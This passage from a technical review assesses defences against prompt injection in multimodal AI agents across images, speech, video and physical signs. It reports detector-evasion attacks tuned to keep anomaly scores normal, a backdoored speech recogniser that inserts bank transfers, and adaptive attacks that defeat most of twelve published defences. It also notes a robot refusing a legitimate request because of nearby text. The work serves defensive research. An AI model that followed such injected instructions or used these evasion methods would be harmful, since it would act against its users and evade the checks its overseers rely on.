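FlowGuard's most direct measure of disagreement between image and text, $R$, was of little use against combined attacks. Yeon and colleagues tested each of the four numbers alone and report the AUC, the probability that a random attack gets a more suspicious score than a random harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5. On VLSU, $R$ had an AUC of about 0.32, so a detector that relied on it would usually have ranked harmless inputs as more suspicious than attacks. Synergy alone exceeded 0.88 on all three attack benchmarks, and removing it from the full detector reduced performance on them the most. The change in the model's certainty when it received both inputs was therefore a more useful signal than disagreement between them.

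The image-only run may also reveal little about the image. A description usually opens with "The" or "A" whatever the picture shows, so the first token may contain little of the picture's meaning. Yeon and colleagues found that rewording the neutral request barely changed the four numbers, and they conclude that the picture drives the image-only prediction. But the numbers would be just as stable if nearly all descriptions began the same way.

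FlowGuard uses the first token partly because it often reflects whether the model is about to refuse or comply. FlowGuard may therefore work mainly by detecting an abnormal start to a response. This would help explain why it also cut the success rate of harmful questions asked without any jailbreak method from 38% to 3%. Accuracy on MOSSBench's sensitive but harmless requests fell only from 82.1% to 79.5%, so FlowGuard isn't simply reacting to alarming subjects.

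### Attacks that aim for a normal score

In one of two tests intended to defeat FlowGuard, Yeon and colleagues computed a string of text and a set of pixel changes separately, each to make LLaVA begin its answer with "Sure, here is". They reasoned that FlowGuard might miss an attack if both inputs pushed the model towards the same words. These attacks succeeded 86.4% of the time without a defence and 11.2% of the time with FlowGuard. Both inputs made the same token most likely, but the probabilities of other tokens still differed, and average synergy was −0.31, compared with +0.42 for harmless inputs. The researchers did not use FlowGuard's scores to adjust either input.

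In the other test, the attacker had full access to the model and minimised both the model's resistance to the harmful request and the distance between the attack's four numbers and the average for harmless inputs. A weight determined how much the distance mattered. FlowGuard flags anomaly scores above 0.5.

| Weight on appearing normal | Attack success before blocking | Average anomaly score | AUC |
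|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5% | 0.82 | 0.962 |
| 0.1 | 88.2% | 0.76 | 0.918 |
| 1 | 42.1% | 0.61 | 0.781 |
| 10 | 6.8% | 0.48 | 0.518 |

The table shows a trade-off between success and stealth, but it doesn't establish Yeon and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker can't have both. It gives average scores, and an attacker needs only some individual attacks that both succeed and evade detection. At a weight of 1, the AUC of 0.781 means that a random attack looked less suspicious than a random harmless input about 22% of the time. Some of those attacks may also have succeeded, but the published figures don't include the share of attacks that succeeded undetected.

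The best weight for the attacker probably lies between 1 and 10, where the average score drops below the threshold, but the experiments included no weights in that range. The attack also aimed for the centre of the harmless inputs, although any point inside the boundary would have been enough. A stronger test would target the isolation forest's score directly.

An attacker can also make the answer start normally and become harmful later. Monitoring three tokens caught 2.1% of the attacks that had passed the one-token check, but it tripled the delay to 3.9 seconds. Yeon and colleagues suggest using the longer check only when an input gets a borderline score, but an attack designed to look normal at the first token might not get one.

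### Three awkward inputs

Some ordinary messages pair an image with unrelated text, but these detectors assume that harmless images and texts fit together and attacks don't. Suppose a user asks the shopping agent to reorder coffee filters and forgets to remove a holiday photo from the message. The agent should ignore the photo, so its prediction will follow the text. Yeon and colleagues illustrate a text jailbreak with a harmful request accompanied by an unrelated photo of a cat, which FlowGuard identifies because the text dominates and the two inputs don't agree. The message about coffee filters could show much the same pattern. Yeon and colleagues trained FlowGuard on questions about the accompanying photo, and they report no false-alarm rate for unrelated pairs.

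A chart that contradicts its caption is harder still. If the caption says that sales rose and the chart shows a fall, the most likely explanation is a careless author. The user may even have asked the agent to find such errors, in which case blocking the input would prevent the task. The detectors may not notice the contradiction anyway. MirrorCheck doesn't use the supplied caption. CIDER measures similarity, and a sales chart may be almost as similar to "sales rose" as to "sales fell". Fares and colleagues compare two images for a related reason, citing evidence that image-text models handle verbs and positions poorly and may treat a sentence as little more than a "bag of words".

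The card in the review photo is a counterexample to the other half of the premise, because it is an attack that matches the user's request. The user wants coffee filters, and the card recommends coffee filters from a different seller. Denoising should leave large printed letters readable, so CIDER would find little change. A caption that mentions the packet and the card would be accurate, so MirrorCheck would probably pass the photo too.

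FlowGuard would also have difficulty because the first token of a web agent's action may not show whether an attack has changed the action. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an action as a function name followed by its arguments, such as a click on a numbered element. Buying from the right seller and buying from the wrong one would both begin with "click" and might differ only in the element's number.

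### Why jailbreak results don't carry over to agents

CIDER and FlowGuard were built for jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. A consistency score can detect different things in the shopping agent's case, because the user is honest and a stranger controls only part of what the agent reads.

CIDER checks the image for traces of the harmful question, so it depends on the typed question being part of the attack, as it is in a jailbreak. In an injection, the typed request is harmless and the image contains traces of something else. In the CrossInject attack described earlier, Wang, Ying and colleagues matched their altered images to the malicious task rather than to the user's request. There is no particular reason why denoising such an image would make it less similar to a request for a recipe, for example. CIDER might detect a drop in similarity if it also compared the image with the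 document containing the planted instruction, but nobody has published such a test.

Attackers also use jailbreaks to get answers that developers train models to refuse, and the model's first token can reveal that it is about to comply. But injected actions often look like ordinary work. In the phone attacks described earlier, the image and the structured text contained the same instruction.

Alarms also affect different people. Refusing a suspected jailbreak mostly inconveniences the person who attempted it, whereas stopping an agent interrupts its honest user. A reviewer could keep agents away from a competitor's product by posting a picture that triggers the detector. With 15 independent checks per task, FlowGuard's 2.4% false-alarm rate would interrupt about 31% of harmless tasks.

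There is little evidence from agents. *WAInjectBench* tested twelve detectors on injections into web agents, using text as well as 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images. Some detectors caught explicit instructions or visible changes to images with moderate to high accuracy, but they largely failed when an attack had no explicit instruction or used imperceptible pixel changes. This matters because image attacks often plant a false statement instead of a command. Only 94 of the 298 captions that the benchmark took from Wu and colleagues' captioner attack contained an explicit instruction.

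Each of the twelve detectors examines either text or images, so the benchmark doesn't measure agreement between the two. The closest method in it is JailGuard, a jailbreak detector that makes altered copies of an input and checks whether the model's responses to them diverge. Xu and colleagues had found that it detected between 32% and 94% of jailbreaks, depending on the model. On the web-agent images, JailGuard caught few attacks and raised more false alarms than the other image detectors.

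Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o caption each picture again to compare image and text inside an agent, but this defence works only if the new captions are accurate.

Surveys nevertheless recommend consistency checks for agents. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a small alignment model to check that modalities agree, but its experiments concern attacks on the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) suggests lightweight consistency signals as an additional guardrail. It also concludes that agents lack effective defences against adversarial inputs in multimodal settings, and expects the problem to remain difficult for a long time.

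## Do the defences work for sound, video and physical sensors?

In the examples so far, the user typed the request, so the software could tell which words came from the user. If the user speaks to the shopping agent, the request arrives through the same microphone as a radio advertisement or a conversation at the next table. The software has to work out who said what before it can separate trusted from untrusted input.

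### Cascades and direct models

*MTVA-Bench* (2026), a paper from the vendor Smallest AI, describes most voice agents as cascades, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the audio, a language model reads the transcript and chooses the reply and any tool calls, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. The alternative is a direct model, which takes in the sound itself. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a model converts audio into tokens or embeddings and processes them together with any text, much as a vision-language model does with an image.

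A cascade is a form of modality isolation because the model that makes decisions receives only text. Transcription removes the speaker's voice and tone, background noise, and any sound that the recogniser doesn't turn into words. But it keeps the words, including those of a spoken injection.

*AudioJailbreak* (2025) comes closest to a measured comparison of the two designs. In one of its attacks, a speech synthesiser read out a computed string of text, and this succeeded more often against direct models than against cascades. The string contained made-up words that a synthesiser can pronounce but a recogniser doesn't reproduce, so part of the attack was lost in transcription. This attack was a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker. No published test seems to have run a third party's injections against both designs, and an injection in ordinary spoken words would probably survive transcription.

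Isolation of this kind doesn't seem to make agents less useful, at least when only the words matter. In *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), cascades made more accurate tool calls than direct models, especially when they had to fill in the details of a call.

### A transcript that mixes voices

A user might say, "Reorder the coffee filters I bought last month," while a voice in a video on a nearby phone says, "And add a gift card." The two may appear in the transcript as one request.

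This is worse than the equivalent problem with images. When a converter describes a picture, the software can at least label the description as untrusted. But a cascade normally puts the transcript where the user's typed request would go, and the rule Narisetty and colleagues use treats that input as trusted. CaMeL-NOVA, the system whose planner never receives the screen's contents, wouldn't help, because its planner would treat the gift card as part of the user's request and include it in the plan.

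A direct model receives both voices but may not use the difference between them. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared two direct models with cascades built on the same language models. Ultravox behaved almost identically to its cascade, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its own. The study concludes that current direct models retain information about how someone spoke but fail to use it.

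Attackers can also target the speech recogniser, as they did the captioner in Wu and colleagues' tests. *Multimodal prompt injection* (Schneider, 2026) recounts an attack in which a 0.64-second sound made the recogniser Whisper transcribe nothing that followed it. The attack succeeded more than 97% of the time. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the attacker tampered with a recogniser during training so that it added an order for a bank transfer whenever it transcribed a particular speaker, here the actor Judi Dench. All four ordinary agents that received these transcripts made harmful transfers. Checking the speaker's voice would not have stopped this, because the right person was speaking.

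Comparing two transcripts might have stopped the bank transfer. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes one method that compares the transcript of a segment with that of the whole recording, and another, MVP-EARS, that compares transcripts from several recognisers. A second recogniser that nobody had tampered with would leave out the bank transfer. Neither method would flag the gift card, because someone really spoke those words and the transcripts would match.

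### Tests on direct models

Chen and colleagues studied attackers who alter a recording that the user gives the agent, such as a meeting or a piece of music. The changes sound like ordinary echo. The attacker needs the model's parameters but doesn't know what the user will ask. Across 13 direct models, the attacks' average success rate ranged from 79% to 96% for six kinds of misbehaviour, including unauthorised tool calls.

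Ultravox was among the most vulnerable models, with attacks succeeding between 86% and 100% of the time in five tests of tool misuse. A direct model can therefore behave like a cascade on ordinary speech and still lack a cascade's protection, because the altered sound doesn't have to pass through a transcript. However, the two studies may have used different versions of Ultravox. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user for confirmation before sending an e-mail, which limited the success rate to 59% for an attack that read the user's calendar and sent it to an outsider.

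The researchers also tested commercial agents from Microsoft and Mistral, using recordings that had worked on local models. The recordings made Microsoft's agent misuse tools 58% of the time, and Mistral's two agents 65% and 41% of the time. An attacker's overall success rate would be somewhat lower, because this test left out recordings that had failed on the local models.

Most of the defences that Chen and colleagues tried did little:

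| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | Success fell by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour |
| Asking the model to review its own answer | Caught 28% of attacks, with 4% false alarms |
| WaveGuard, which distorts the audio and checks whether the output changes | Little better than guessing |
| A detector trained on the model's attention patterns | Caught 93% of attacks, but 69% once the attacker adapted |

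WaveGuard was designed for speech recognisers and checks consistency by comparing two transcripts. A direct model produces no transcript, so the researchers compared its token probabilities instead, which may partly explain WaveGuard's poor result. When the attacker adapted to the attention detector, the attack success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points, while the share of attacks the detector missed rose from 7% to 31%.

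In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a different attacker, who has no access to the model and plays speech near the device while the user is talking. They tested ten ways of disguising the injected speech on 11 direct models. The attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average, and the share of users' instructions that the models carried out correctly fell from 76% to 25%.

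Gemini 3 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the lowest, at 27%. But Flash-Lite carried out only 42% of instructions correctly without an attack, so its low rate may be due mainly to poor comprehension. Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, which may have introduced some error. In a separate demonstration on a commercial phone, an injected command made the Doubao assistant share the user's live location.

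### Checking who is speaking

Liu and colleagues' defence, CADV, checks the audio before the agent receives it:

1. A separation model splits the recording into two tracks, the dominant voice and whatever remains. If the second track is very quiet, CADV ignores it.
2. Another model converts each track into an embedding that represents the speaker's voice, and software measures how similar the two are.
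3. A recogniser transcribes the second track. Software discards it if it contains only laughter, filler words or too little text.
4. CADV blocks the input if the second track is loud enough, comes from a different voice and contains meaningful words.

The user doesn't have to register a voice in advance. The table gives average attack success rates, calculated from Liu and colleagues' results for the ten attacks.

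| Type of injected speech | Without CADV | With CADV |
|---|---|---|
| Inaudible to people | 76% | 18% |
| Audible but distorted | 34% | 7% |
| Audible but easy to misunderstand, such as a foreign language | 57% | 23% |
| All ten attacks | 49% | 14% |

CADV's false-alarm rate depends heavily on the background noise. It blocked at most 1.5% of harmless instructions with noise from a station, a street, a bus or a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room. The third step probably contributes to the higher rates, because it checks whether the second voice said something meaningful, and ordinary conversation nearby would count.

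CADV also has no record of the user's voice, so it assumes the dominant voice is the user's. If an attacker's recording plays after the user has stopped talking, there may be only one voice and nothing to compare it with. Liu and colleagues tested only overlapping speech. They expect CADV to be less reliable when the attacker replays or clones the user's voice, but leave testing this to future work.

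Some attacks leave traces in the signal. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes EarArray, which detects ultrasonic commands by comparing how strongly the sound reaches several microphones. This works regardless of the words used or the voice copied, but it wouldn't catch an attacker who uses an ordinary loudspeaker.

### The right voice is not enough

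Knowing who spoke doesn't settle whether the agent should act. Wang and colleagues separate three questions: who spoke, whether that person was addressing the agent, and whether that person may give this instruction. They write the agent's decision as

$$\hat{a} = P(\hat{s}, \hat{d}, u, c),$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the agent's estimate of the speaker, $\hat{d}$ its estimate of the person or device addressed, $u$ the requested operation and $c$ the context. $P$ is the policy, which returns 1 to allow the operation and 0 to refuse it. Security fails if the policy returns 1 for the estimates when it would have returned 0 for the true speaker and addressee.

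Recognising a speaker's voice doesn't establish that they are addressing the agent or that they have authority to instruct it. A user who says "We should order the expensive ones" may be talking to a friend. A child who asks the agent to buy sweets is addressing it but may have no authority to spend money. *Voice Agents* (2026) treats a recognised voice as evidence of who spoke, not as permission to act.

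The words still need checking too, because a user might read aloud a stranger's review that contains an instruction, just as they might paste untrusted text into a typed request. The instruction would then be in the user's voice.

*From Intent to Action* (2026) presents a test of this for cars. A language model receives the transcribed command, information about the speaker and source, the state of the vehicle and the available tools, then chooses one of seven kinds of decision. For example, it may unlock the doors when the car is parked but should refuse at motorway speed. It may need to ask for confirmation if it can't authenticate the speaker.

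Limits on an agent's tools can help even when it misjudges the speaker. *Aegis* (2026) tested attacks on voice agents for banking, IT support and logistics. Restricting the agents to predefined database queries reduced identity fraud and data theft, but attackers could still waste resources or gain extra privileges.

Wang and colleagues conclude that few tests follow an attack on a voice agent from the sound to the resulting action and also check who spoke, to whom, and with what authority. They also find that systems restricting an agent's tool calls rarely use information about who spoke. Chen and colleagues tested only direct models, as did Liu and colleagues, so neither team's success rates apply to the cascades that Smallest AI considers more common.

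### Frames, soundtrack and subtitles

A video gives a validator more to compare. The validator could transcribe the soundtrack, run OCR on the frames, and align both with the subtitle file by timestamp. If the subtitles contain an instruction that nobody speaks, the validator would flag it. It could also flag text that appears briefly on screen and is unrelated to what people are saying.

Much of this disagreement would be harmless. Subtitles may translate speech or describe sounds, and a lecturer's slides contain words the lecturer never says. The validator would also have to examine the same frames as the model. If the model samples one frame per second and the validator samples different ones, an instruction could appear only in the model's frames, much as resizing an image can reveal an instruction that a filter missed.

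Agreement between a video's sound, images and text would be little evidence that the video is safe if one person made all of it. For example, a reviewer could upload a clip about coffee filters and, in the soundtrack, tell AI shopping assistants to buy from another seller. If the shop's software generates subtitles from that soundtrack, they will match it because they repeat the same instruction.

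There seems to be no published test of such a check, on an agent or otherwise. *SceneJail* (2026) tests a simpler defence against jailbreaks, which examines each frame and blocks the video if any frame looks unsafe. This defence worked well when a single frame contained the whole harmful request, but much less well when the attacker spread the request over successive frames. Separate filters for each modality have the same weakness when a request is split across modalities. *ARGUS* (2025) and *Erase the Injected Region* (2026), which the next section covers, also deal with sound and video, but by changing how the model responds to injected instructions.

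### Cameras, lidar and radar

Robots and self-driving cars have sensors that work in physically different ways. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar with radio waves. If the camera's software reports a car ahead, the vehicle can check the lidar data for a solid surface in the same direction. With only two sensors, the vehicle can't tell which is wrong when they disagree, but a third can break the tie.

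Fusion models combine inputs such as sound, video and sensor readings in a single neural network, but this doesn't automatically protect them when one input is corrupted. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) showed that worst-case corruption of one input could make a model with three inputs fail, even though the other two were intact. The researchers proposed a defence that uses consistency among the inputs to limit the influence of the corrupted one. They report that it made models more robust in tests of action recognition, object detection and sentiment analysis, without reducing performance on clean data.

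This defence assumes that the attacker controls only one input. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) attacked both sensors of a self-driving system at the same time in the physical world. If neither sensor detects an object, comparing their outputs will not reveal it.

An attacker may not need to control both sensors. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes an attack that fakes only lidar readings but keeps them consistent with the camera's data. A camera measures an object's direction fairly precisely but its distance much less precisely, so false lidar readings in the right direction can give the wrong distance without contradicting the image. Radar would measure distance too, but *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on the sensors of self-driving vehicles, cites a 2023 attack on radar as well.

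### Signs that robots can read

Attackers have a much cheaper method against agents that use vision-language models. These agents read text in the scene, so a written sign can work as an injection. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used such signs to redirect agents that land drones, drive cars and track objects from the air, and also tested the attack on a real robotic vehicle.

Lidar doesn't help against instructions on a physical sign, because the sign is really there. It can confirm that a flat board stands ten metres ahead, but not that the agent should obey the words on it. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a robot arm running on GPT-4o without protection ignored text it should have followed and followed text it should have ignored. It missed a handwritten warning that a toy's paint was wet and tried to put the toy in a box. It also refused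 a legitimate request because an artwork nearby contained the words "stop look around". A second sensor would only have confirmed that both pieces of text existed.

A second source of information therefore helps only if the attacker can't control it and it measures the fact the decision depends on. The same is true of the voice and video checks.

| What the agent needs to know | Second source | Could the attacker control it? | Does it measure that fact? |
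|---|---|---|---|
| Which words someone spoke | Another speech recogniser | Only by fooling or tampering with both | Yes |
| Whether the user spoke them | Another speech recogniser | Same as above | No |
| Whether a video's instruction is genuine | Its subtitles | Yes, if the attacker made the video | No |
| Whether an obstacle is ahead | Lidar | Yes, with more effort | Yes |
| Whether to obey a sign | Lidar | Not necessary | No |
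| Whether a permanent road sign belongs there | A map from a trusted supplier | Not by putting up a sign | Yes |

A map comes closest to establishing whether a sign is official, because it can show that the road authority put a stop sign at a particular junction. But drivers must also obey temporary signs at roadworks, which a map may not include. Ignoring every unmapped sign would make a car less vulnerable to printed injections, but it would put road workers at greater risk. Indoor robots usually have no comparable record of which notices to obey.

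*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on a robot that sorts objects, using 20 attack prompts, three scene arrangements and three wordings of the user's command. Warning the model in its prompt was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model, and a two-stage verification was 85% to 100% effective. Masking all text in the image before the model received it was 100% effective, but if each prompt was tried only once, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

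None of the three defences uses a second sensor. The older sensor-fusion experiments tested whether a system perceives objects correctly, but a robot can perceive a sign correctly and still be wrong to follow it. Neither kind of test shows how well a complete robot would do if it combined sensor checks with a rule about whose signs to obey. Masking removes all writing, so the robot needs no such rule, but it would also have hidden the warning about the wet paint.

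## Do models trained to resist injection still need isolation?

A developer can also change the model instead of its inputs, so that the model reads the card in the review photo but still carries on with the user's request. This needs no masks or page labels, and the agent keeps its full view of the screen. Researchers have built two such methods for images, video and sound, and the large developers also train their commercial models to resist injection.

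### Steering a model's activations

As a neural network processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *ARGUS* first tested whether activations differ when a model follows an injected instruction instead of the user's. The researchers gave models media containing an injected instruction, followed by either the correct answer to the user's question or the answer the attacker wanted. They fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to the activations at each layer. At most layers, the probe distinguished the two cases almost perfectly.

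The probe gives activations $a$ a score of $w \cdot a + b$, which is positive if the model is following the attacker. Steering changes the activations just enough to move the score to the user's side:

$$a' = a - \alpha w, \qquad \alpha = \max\left(0,\ \frac{w \cdot a + b + \tau}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\right).$$

The new score is $-\tau$, where $\tau$ is a safety margin. If the score was already at or below $-\tau$, $\alpha$ is zero and nothing changes. Steering too strongly made the models worse at the user's task, and some directions hurt performance more than others. ARGUS therefore learns a mix of directions that blocks injections while keeping the answers accurate.

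The full defence has three stages, all within a single run of the model:

1. While the model produces its first token, a probe in the early layers checks the input for an injection. If it finds none, the model answers normally.
2. If it finds one, ARGUS steers the middle layers at every token.
3. At the last token, a probe in the late layers checks whether the model is still following the injection. If so, ARGUS replaces the answer with a refusal.

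The tests used two open models with about seven billion parameters each. The attacker placed a block of text beside an image, added a short clip of text to a video, or added synthesised speech to a recording. Each cell below shows the attack success rate, followed by the share of users' questions that the model answered correctly under attack.

| Defence | Image | Video | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
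| None | 25.1% / 30.9% | 28.2% / 25.4% | 12.6% / 45.6% |
| Warning about injections in the system prompt | 10.7% / 38.2% | 26.9% / 25.4% | 27.9% / 7.5% |
| Prompt to ignore instructions in the media | 31.5% / 24.5% | 32.9% / 21.8% | 28.0% / 24.3% |
| Random noise added to the media | 7.6% / 34.3% | 9.6% / 18.7% | 0.0% / 42.8% |
| Another model edits the injection out | 0.0% / 48.5% | 1.5% / 32.5% | not available |
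| Training on examples of attacks | 2.3% / 41.1% | 1.6% / 35.9% | 1.4% / 55.8% |
| ARGUS | 0.1% / 46.3% | 0.1% / 37.8% | 0.0% / 58.0% |

Without an attack or a defence, the models answered 49.6%, 37.6% and 65.7% of the questions correctly. ARGUS did not change those figures on clean inputs, but noise lowered the figure for sound to 41.0%. The two prompts more than doubled attack success on sound, perhaps because they drew the model's attention to the injected speech.

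Editing the injection out worked slightly better than ARGUS on images, but it took 13 seconds per image and almost ten minutes per video, while ARGUS added a few milliseconds. Some of ARGUS's protection comes from refusals, since attack success on images rose to 4.3% without its third stage.

### Learning to answer as if the injection were blank

*Erase the Injected Region* (2026) describes ERASE, which retrains the model instead of intervening each time it runs. Training uses two copies of the model. The student receives the attacked media. The teacher, which stays fixed, receives the same media with the injection replaced by a white patch, silence or black frames. The student writes an answer, and at each token $t$ the training penalises the difference between their predictions:

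$$\ell_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid \bar{x}, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $x$ is the attacked input, $\bar{x}$ is the version with the injection blanked out, and $y_{<t}$ is the student's answer so far. The student learns to respond as if the injection were blanked out while still using the rest of the picture or recording. The injection's location is needed only during training.

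On ARGUS's own benchmark, ERASE reduced attack success to 0.0% for all three modalities on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni. With 1,000 test items per modality, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and every item used the same kind of request, to output a random string. A second test used 75 different instructions, such as changing the language of the answer or adding an advertisement. The results for the larger model are below, in the same format as before.

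| Defence | Image | Video | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% / 46.0% | 16.2% / 35.7% | 52.5% / 34.9% |
| ARGUS | 4.4% / 47.4% | 0.6% / 37.5% | 6.7% / 25.9% |
| SecOPD | 0.0% / 57.4% | 0.8% / 38.0% | 0.0% / 64.6% |
| ERASE | 0.1% / 58.2% | 0.2% / 39.5% | 0.2% / 63.6% |

SecOPD, a related training method designed for text injections, did about as well. Blanking out the injection may therefore matter less than having a teacher correct the student at every token. In another test, training with a teacher that received the unattacked media also reduced attack success to zero. But that student lost more of its other abilities, and its error rate in transcribing speech rose to 22%, compared with 9% for ERASE.

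ARGUS did much worse in the ERASE paper's tests than in its own, especially on sound. The paper measured how much the model's predictions changed when the injection was blanked out. On sound, ARGUS reduced this measure only from 6.26 to 5.15, while ERASE reduced it to 0.0095. ARGUS stopped the model from producing the output the attacker wanted, but the injected speech still disrupted the model's answer to the user.

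They also report that ARGUS refused 83% to 96% of ordinary maths problems, depending on whether they had trained it on images or sound. This result is hard to interpret because ARGUS's published design runs the refusal stage only after the first stage has found an injection, yet these refusals happened without any steering. The re-test applied the refusal stage to answers generated beforehand, so it may have refused answers that the original system would have let through.

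Both methods were developed for question answering, and their test injections are separate from the useful part of the media, whereas the card in the review photo is part of the scene. The card could also contain a false claim instead of an instruction, such as that the packet is last month's product in a new design. A model that follows the user's instruction perfectly might still act on this claim and order the wrong filters.

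### What adaptive attackers did to twelve defences

The ERASE researchers acknowledge that they did not test adaptive attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) show why this matters in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked each of the twelve published defences mentioned in the first section with a loop that proposes an injection, scores the result, keeps the best attempts and revises them. Depending on the defence, a search program, a model trained by trial and error or a person revised the attempts.

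| Type of defence | Name | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers; StruQ | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filtering | Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |
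| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

None of these defences is multimodal or isolates the planner from untrusted content, and the attacks were all text. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, deal with jailbreaks, and the other ten with injection.

MetaSecAlign trains a model to prefer the user's instruction. Attacks from a fixed set of text injections succeeded against it 2% of the time, and the adaptive attack raised that to 96%. ERASE used the same method as a baseline, and no more than 0.1% of attacks succeeded against it on the paper's main multimodal test. That baseline used a different model, so the 96% may not carry over. Still, a near-zero score on that test evidently doesn't show that a defence would survive an adaptive attacker.

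MELON is the closest of the twelve defences to cross-modal validation. It runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same content, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. The search program found injections that took effect only in the first run, even when Nasr and colleagues gave it no information about the second.

Adaptive attacks could be worse on images than on text. Text is hard to optimise automatically because an attacker has to swap whole words, and a small change can have unpredictable effects. An attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts, and Nasr and colleagues describe the standard image attacks as more reliable than their own text attacks. ARGUS assumes that the attacker has no access to the model's parameters, but an attacker would have that access if the agent were built on a published open model.

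Image classifiers gained real robustness when developers generated new attacks against them throughout training, at least for the kinds of attack used. ERASE, by contrast, prepares its injections in advance.

### Results for commercial models

Large developers can do much more training than academic groups. Seip and colleagues, who built the masking system SA-CUA, also ran ten of their hard attack tasks on two Claude models without the mask. They used Anthropic's computer-use service with its default settings, which include safety classifiers.

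Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed all ten tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 completed eight. In the other two, a phishing e-mail from an address resembling a colleague's led it to send a sales report to the impersonator. Ten failed attacks are compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 26%, and the trial can't separate the effect of training from that of the classifiers. Still, the trial shows a recent model doing difficult work under attack without the loss of utility that isolation causes.

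Developers publish larger tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the largest improvement in agent safety over Opus 4.8 was in resistance to injection, including for agents that use a computer or browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% attack success rate for browser agents across 129 scenarios. This result is compatible with failure in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

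Earlier models did much worse on screens:

- For Opus 4.5 in a browser, Anthropic reports that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The attacker was adaptive and had 100 attempts per environment.
- For Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, VentureBeat gives a success rate of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it was still 57.1% by the 200th.
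- For Opus 4.8 in a browser, a post on the site DEV Community, *Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate*, gives 31.5% for the model alone and 0.5% with safeguards. The attacker was adaptive here too.

The tests may have used different attackers and counted success differently, so the rise from 8.0% to 31.5% doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 4.8 was the weaker model. The Opus 4.8 figures show how much of an agent's resistance can come from safeguards around the model. These results are grouped by what the agent operates, so they don't show how many injections were in images.

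The security firm Gray Swan tests injection more generally. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts, as reported in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
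| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

The choice of model matters a great deal, but it is hard to compare how well different developers' models resist injection through screens. When Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection tests for four kinds of agent, including computer-use and browser agents. OpenAI published one test, which covered connectors to other services, used known attacks and gave a single score, while Google published none.

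### A small rate over many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For a success rate of 0.1% and 1,000 attempts, this is $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$.

Real attempts aren't independent, as the Opus 4.5 figures in the first section showed. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate for a single attempt was 3.1%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 38%, but the measured figure was 20.0%. An attacker who keeps trying against one user therefore gains less than the formula predicts.

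For a company with many users, the average number of successes matters more, and calculating it doesn't require the attempts to be independent. At a 0.1% success rate, a thousand attempts produce one success on average, and a million produce a thousand. The successes may also come all at once if one attacker finds an injection that works and posts it on many pages.

$p$ would have to be about 0.001% to keep the chance of any success in 1,000 independent attempts below 1%. Confirming that rate at 95% confidence would take roughly 300,000 failed attacks in a row, and the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test. Willison (2026), who proposed the dual-LLM pattern, discusses an assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts. He accepts that training makes attacks much harder but still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

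Isolation avoids this problem for injections that try to add an action. If the planner finishes its plan before anything reads the screen, an injection can't add an action to it, however many times the attacker tries. But this guarantee doesn't cover false values or misdirected clicks, so developers can still only measure how often those attacks succeed.

### When is the guarantee worth its cost?

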